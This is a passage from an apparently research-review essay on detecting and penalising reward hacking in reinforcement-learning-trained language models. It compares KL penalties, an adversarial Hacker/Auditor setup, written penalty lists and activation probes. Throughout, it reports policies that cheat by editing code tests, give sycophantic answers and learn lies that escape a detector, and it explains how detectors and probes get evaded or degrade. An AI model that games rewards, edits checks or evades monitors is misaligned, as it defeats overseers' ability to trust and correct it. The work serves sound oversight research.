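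Damani and colleagues found that KL penalties did not help prevent cheating on Countdown-Code. They tried weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The largest is a fifth of the weight at which honesty began to appear in the lie-detector study. Policies trained with weights that low also misbehaved in that study, so the two studies agree over the range they both cover.

The low weights seem a likelier cause than the one Damani and colleagues suggest, which is that the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model one token at a time, and a cheating answer looks close to the reference because it reuses most of the tokens of an honest one. Cundy and Gleave computed the penalty over whole replies instead. But the average KL divergence for a whole answer is exactly the sum of the averages for its tokens, so counting by token shouldn't by itself hide a cheating policy's distance from the reference.

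If the reference model misbehaves with probability p, a policy that always misbehaves has a KL divergence from it of at least log(1/p). With a KL weight of β, its KL penalty is therefore at least β · log(1/p).

| How often the reference model misbehaves | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Once in a million | 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

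On Countdown-Code, a successful edit of the tests earned 1, while an honest attempt passed only about 20 per cent of the time early on, so cheating had an advantage of about 0.8. At β = 0.01, a much smaller advantage would be enough to favour cheating, even if the reference model cheated only once in a million answers. In the lie-detector study, an undetected lie had an advantage of at most 1, and probably less in practice, because the reward model could not reliably predict which lies the detector would miss. The reference model also rarely lied, so a β of 0.05 or 0.1 could be enough to outweigh the advantage of lying.

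The bound also explains why a KL penalty needs an honest reference model. Jiang and colleagues' prompt allowed cheating, and about a fifth of the attempts in their training data contained a shortcut. With a KL weight of 0.1 and no detector, 85 per cent of passing solutions were cheats. When they added a fixed detector with λ at 10, the share fell to 4.7 per cent. It was 2.8 per cent when they also cut the KL weight to 0.0001, so the detector worked with almost no KL penalty. A lie can take many more forms than a program that prints memorised answers, which may be why a KL penalty mattered more in the lie-detector study.

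### Practising against an adversary first

An overseer could also train the detector against an adversary before the real training begins. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a frozen reward model to train two networks. The "Hacker" is a language model that learns to score highly on the reward model without being detected by the "Auditor". The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is good rather than an exploit. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward multiplied by A² or A³.

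The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | With KL penalty | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Average response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |

A sycophantic answer gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees. The KL penalty reduced all three problems, but in the sycophancy test it also lowered helpfulness from 79.2 to 70.1. Helpfulness in that test was 78.6 with the Auditor. The Auditor worked least well on code, where the policy still cheated nearly five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

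The study also measured how much the training schedule matters, which most of the earlier experiments left open. By default, the Auditor starts with one update for every five Hacker updates. After 200 steps, it updates only when the Hacker is fooling it. A replay buffer holds 1,000 past exploits that the Auditor missed. Four changes to this setup each made the Auditor less effective, though still useful. Removing the initial phase raised cheating on code from 18.4 to 25.5 per cent, and shrinking the buffer to 250 exploits raised it to 25.0. Updating the Auditor once for every three Hacker updates raised it to 24.1, and once for every ten raised it to 22.2.

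Part of the benefit came from keeping the Auditor separate from the reward model. When Beigi and colleagues instead used the Hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model, the new policy cheated on code 32.3 per cent of the time.

When a Hacker was trained only to cheat on code, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. This might mean that both behaviours come from a common disposition, which is what an intent model would be meant to detect. The Auditor does not seem to have detected one. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected cheating on code with an AUROC of only 0.58, barely better than guessing, and reduced that cheating from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, whereas an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6 per cent. The Auditor evidently learned signs of particular exploits, so it would protect the real run only against exploits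 similar to those the Hacker found.

### Penalties written during the run

Baldo and colleagues also changed what they penalised during the real run, but they revised a list of written penalties instead of retraining a classifier. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers from the 35-billion-parameter policy and could add one penalty to the list. Each penalty that applied to an answer lowered that answer's reward by 0.5. In clinical counselling, the list gained 20 penalties over 200 steps.

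Towards the end of training, the penalised policy scored 3.84 on an outside counselling benchmark, compared with 3.39 for a policy trained on the reward model alone, which had peaked at 3.69. In creative writing, the scores were 60.8 and 56.0. The habits were often trivial, such as beginning counselling replies with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of replies that began this way grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With the method, the share grew in the same way until the method added a penalty for it, so the policy always had some time to benefit from a new habit.

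When they retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, they added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one (78.6 per cent, compared with 78.5), and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different habits. An agent could easily exploit a retrained intent model in the same way, by cheating in ways that were not in the new training data.

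A penalty is also dropped from the list, by design, once none of the sampled answers triggers it. If the habit returned later, it would go unpenalised until the language model detected it again. Keeping every penalty would avoid this, but the judge would have more to check on every answer.

These penalties target visible patterns in the text that a reader could object to without knowing the policy's goal. Learning to identify the goal is harder, because the same pattern may serve different goals and a policy may pursue one goal through several patterns.

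### Rewards that come from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Cundy and Gleave report that Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by using a linear probe for it to help choose the best of several candidate answers. Choosing among finished answers puts much less pressure on the probe than reinforcement learning, because the selection does not itself train the model to produce answers that the probe misjudges.

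*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, or false claims that a model makes up. The system learned to retract or correct its own claims, and the probes used the features of the original model rather than those of the changing policy. Hallucinations fell by 58 per cent when the system chose the best of 32 candidates. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy hallucinating less, and the rest came from the corrections. An overseer who wants to change an agent's aims would need this kind of breakdown, because a system's output can improve a good deal while the underlying policy changes only slightly.

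A probe's gradients can also be used to train the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that this kind of training suppressed reward hacking but badly degraded the original probe. A new linear probe, fitted to the trained model, could detect the behaviour again. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the training also reduced sycophancy, and refitting the probe was enough to restore monitoring. These results are more encouraging than might be expected from the experiments on removing personal information from text, where a fresh classifier found information that should have been removed. But an overseer who kept relying on the original probe could no longer have monitored the model reliably.

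### How far the tests are from the full loop

A full test would need a detector that infers goals and keeps learning while the policy trains, and a policy about as capable as those in use.

| Study | What the detector estimates | Does it learn during the policy's run? | Largest policy trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Whether an answer resembles the demonstrations | Yes | 8 billion parameters |
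| Cundy and Gleave | Whether a reply is a lie | No | 8 billion |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether code takes a shortcut | No | 8 billion |
| Beigi and colleagues | Whether a high-scoring answer is an exploit | Only in the practice contest | 8 billion |
| Baldo and colleagues | Whether an answer shows a listed habit | The list changes, but the judge does not | 35 billion |

*IR³* infers an objective but keeps it frozen. Of the others, the lie detector comes closest to detecting intent, because lying normally involves an aim to mislead. But Cundy and Gleave label any reply that contradicts the given facts as deceptive, which doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

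The behaviour of larger models is hard to predict. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in deception among policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their detector improved with size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters, so lying should earn less reward. But they expect larger reward models to need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. They also note that developers now train reasoning models with ever lower KL weights, which weakens a restraint that kept some of the policies in the study honest.

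The runs were also short. Training on Countdown-Code lasted about 117 steps, because it made one pass through the data with 128 puzzles per step. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and Jiang and colleagues for at most 360. The word-frequency detector that Jiang and colleagues tested had failed by step 240, so a detector that still works after 100 or 200 steps may fail in a longer run.
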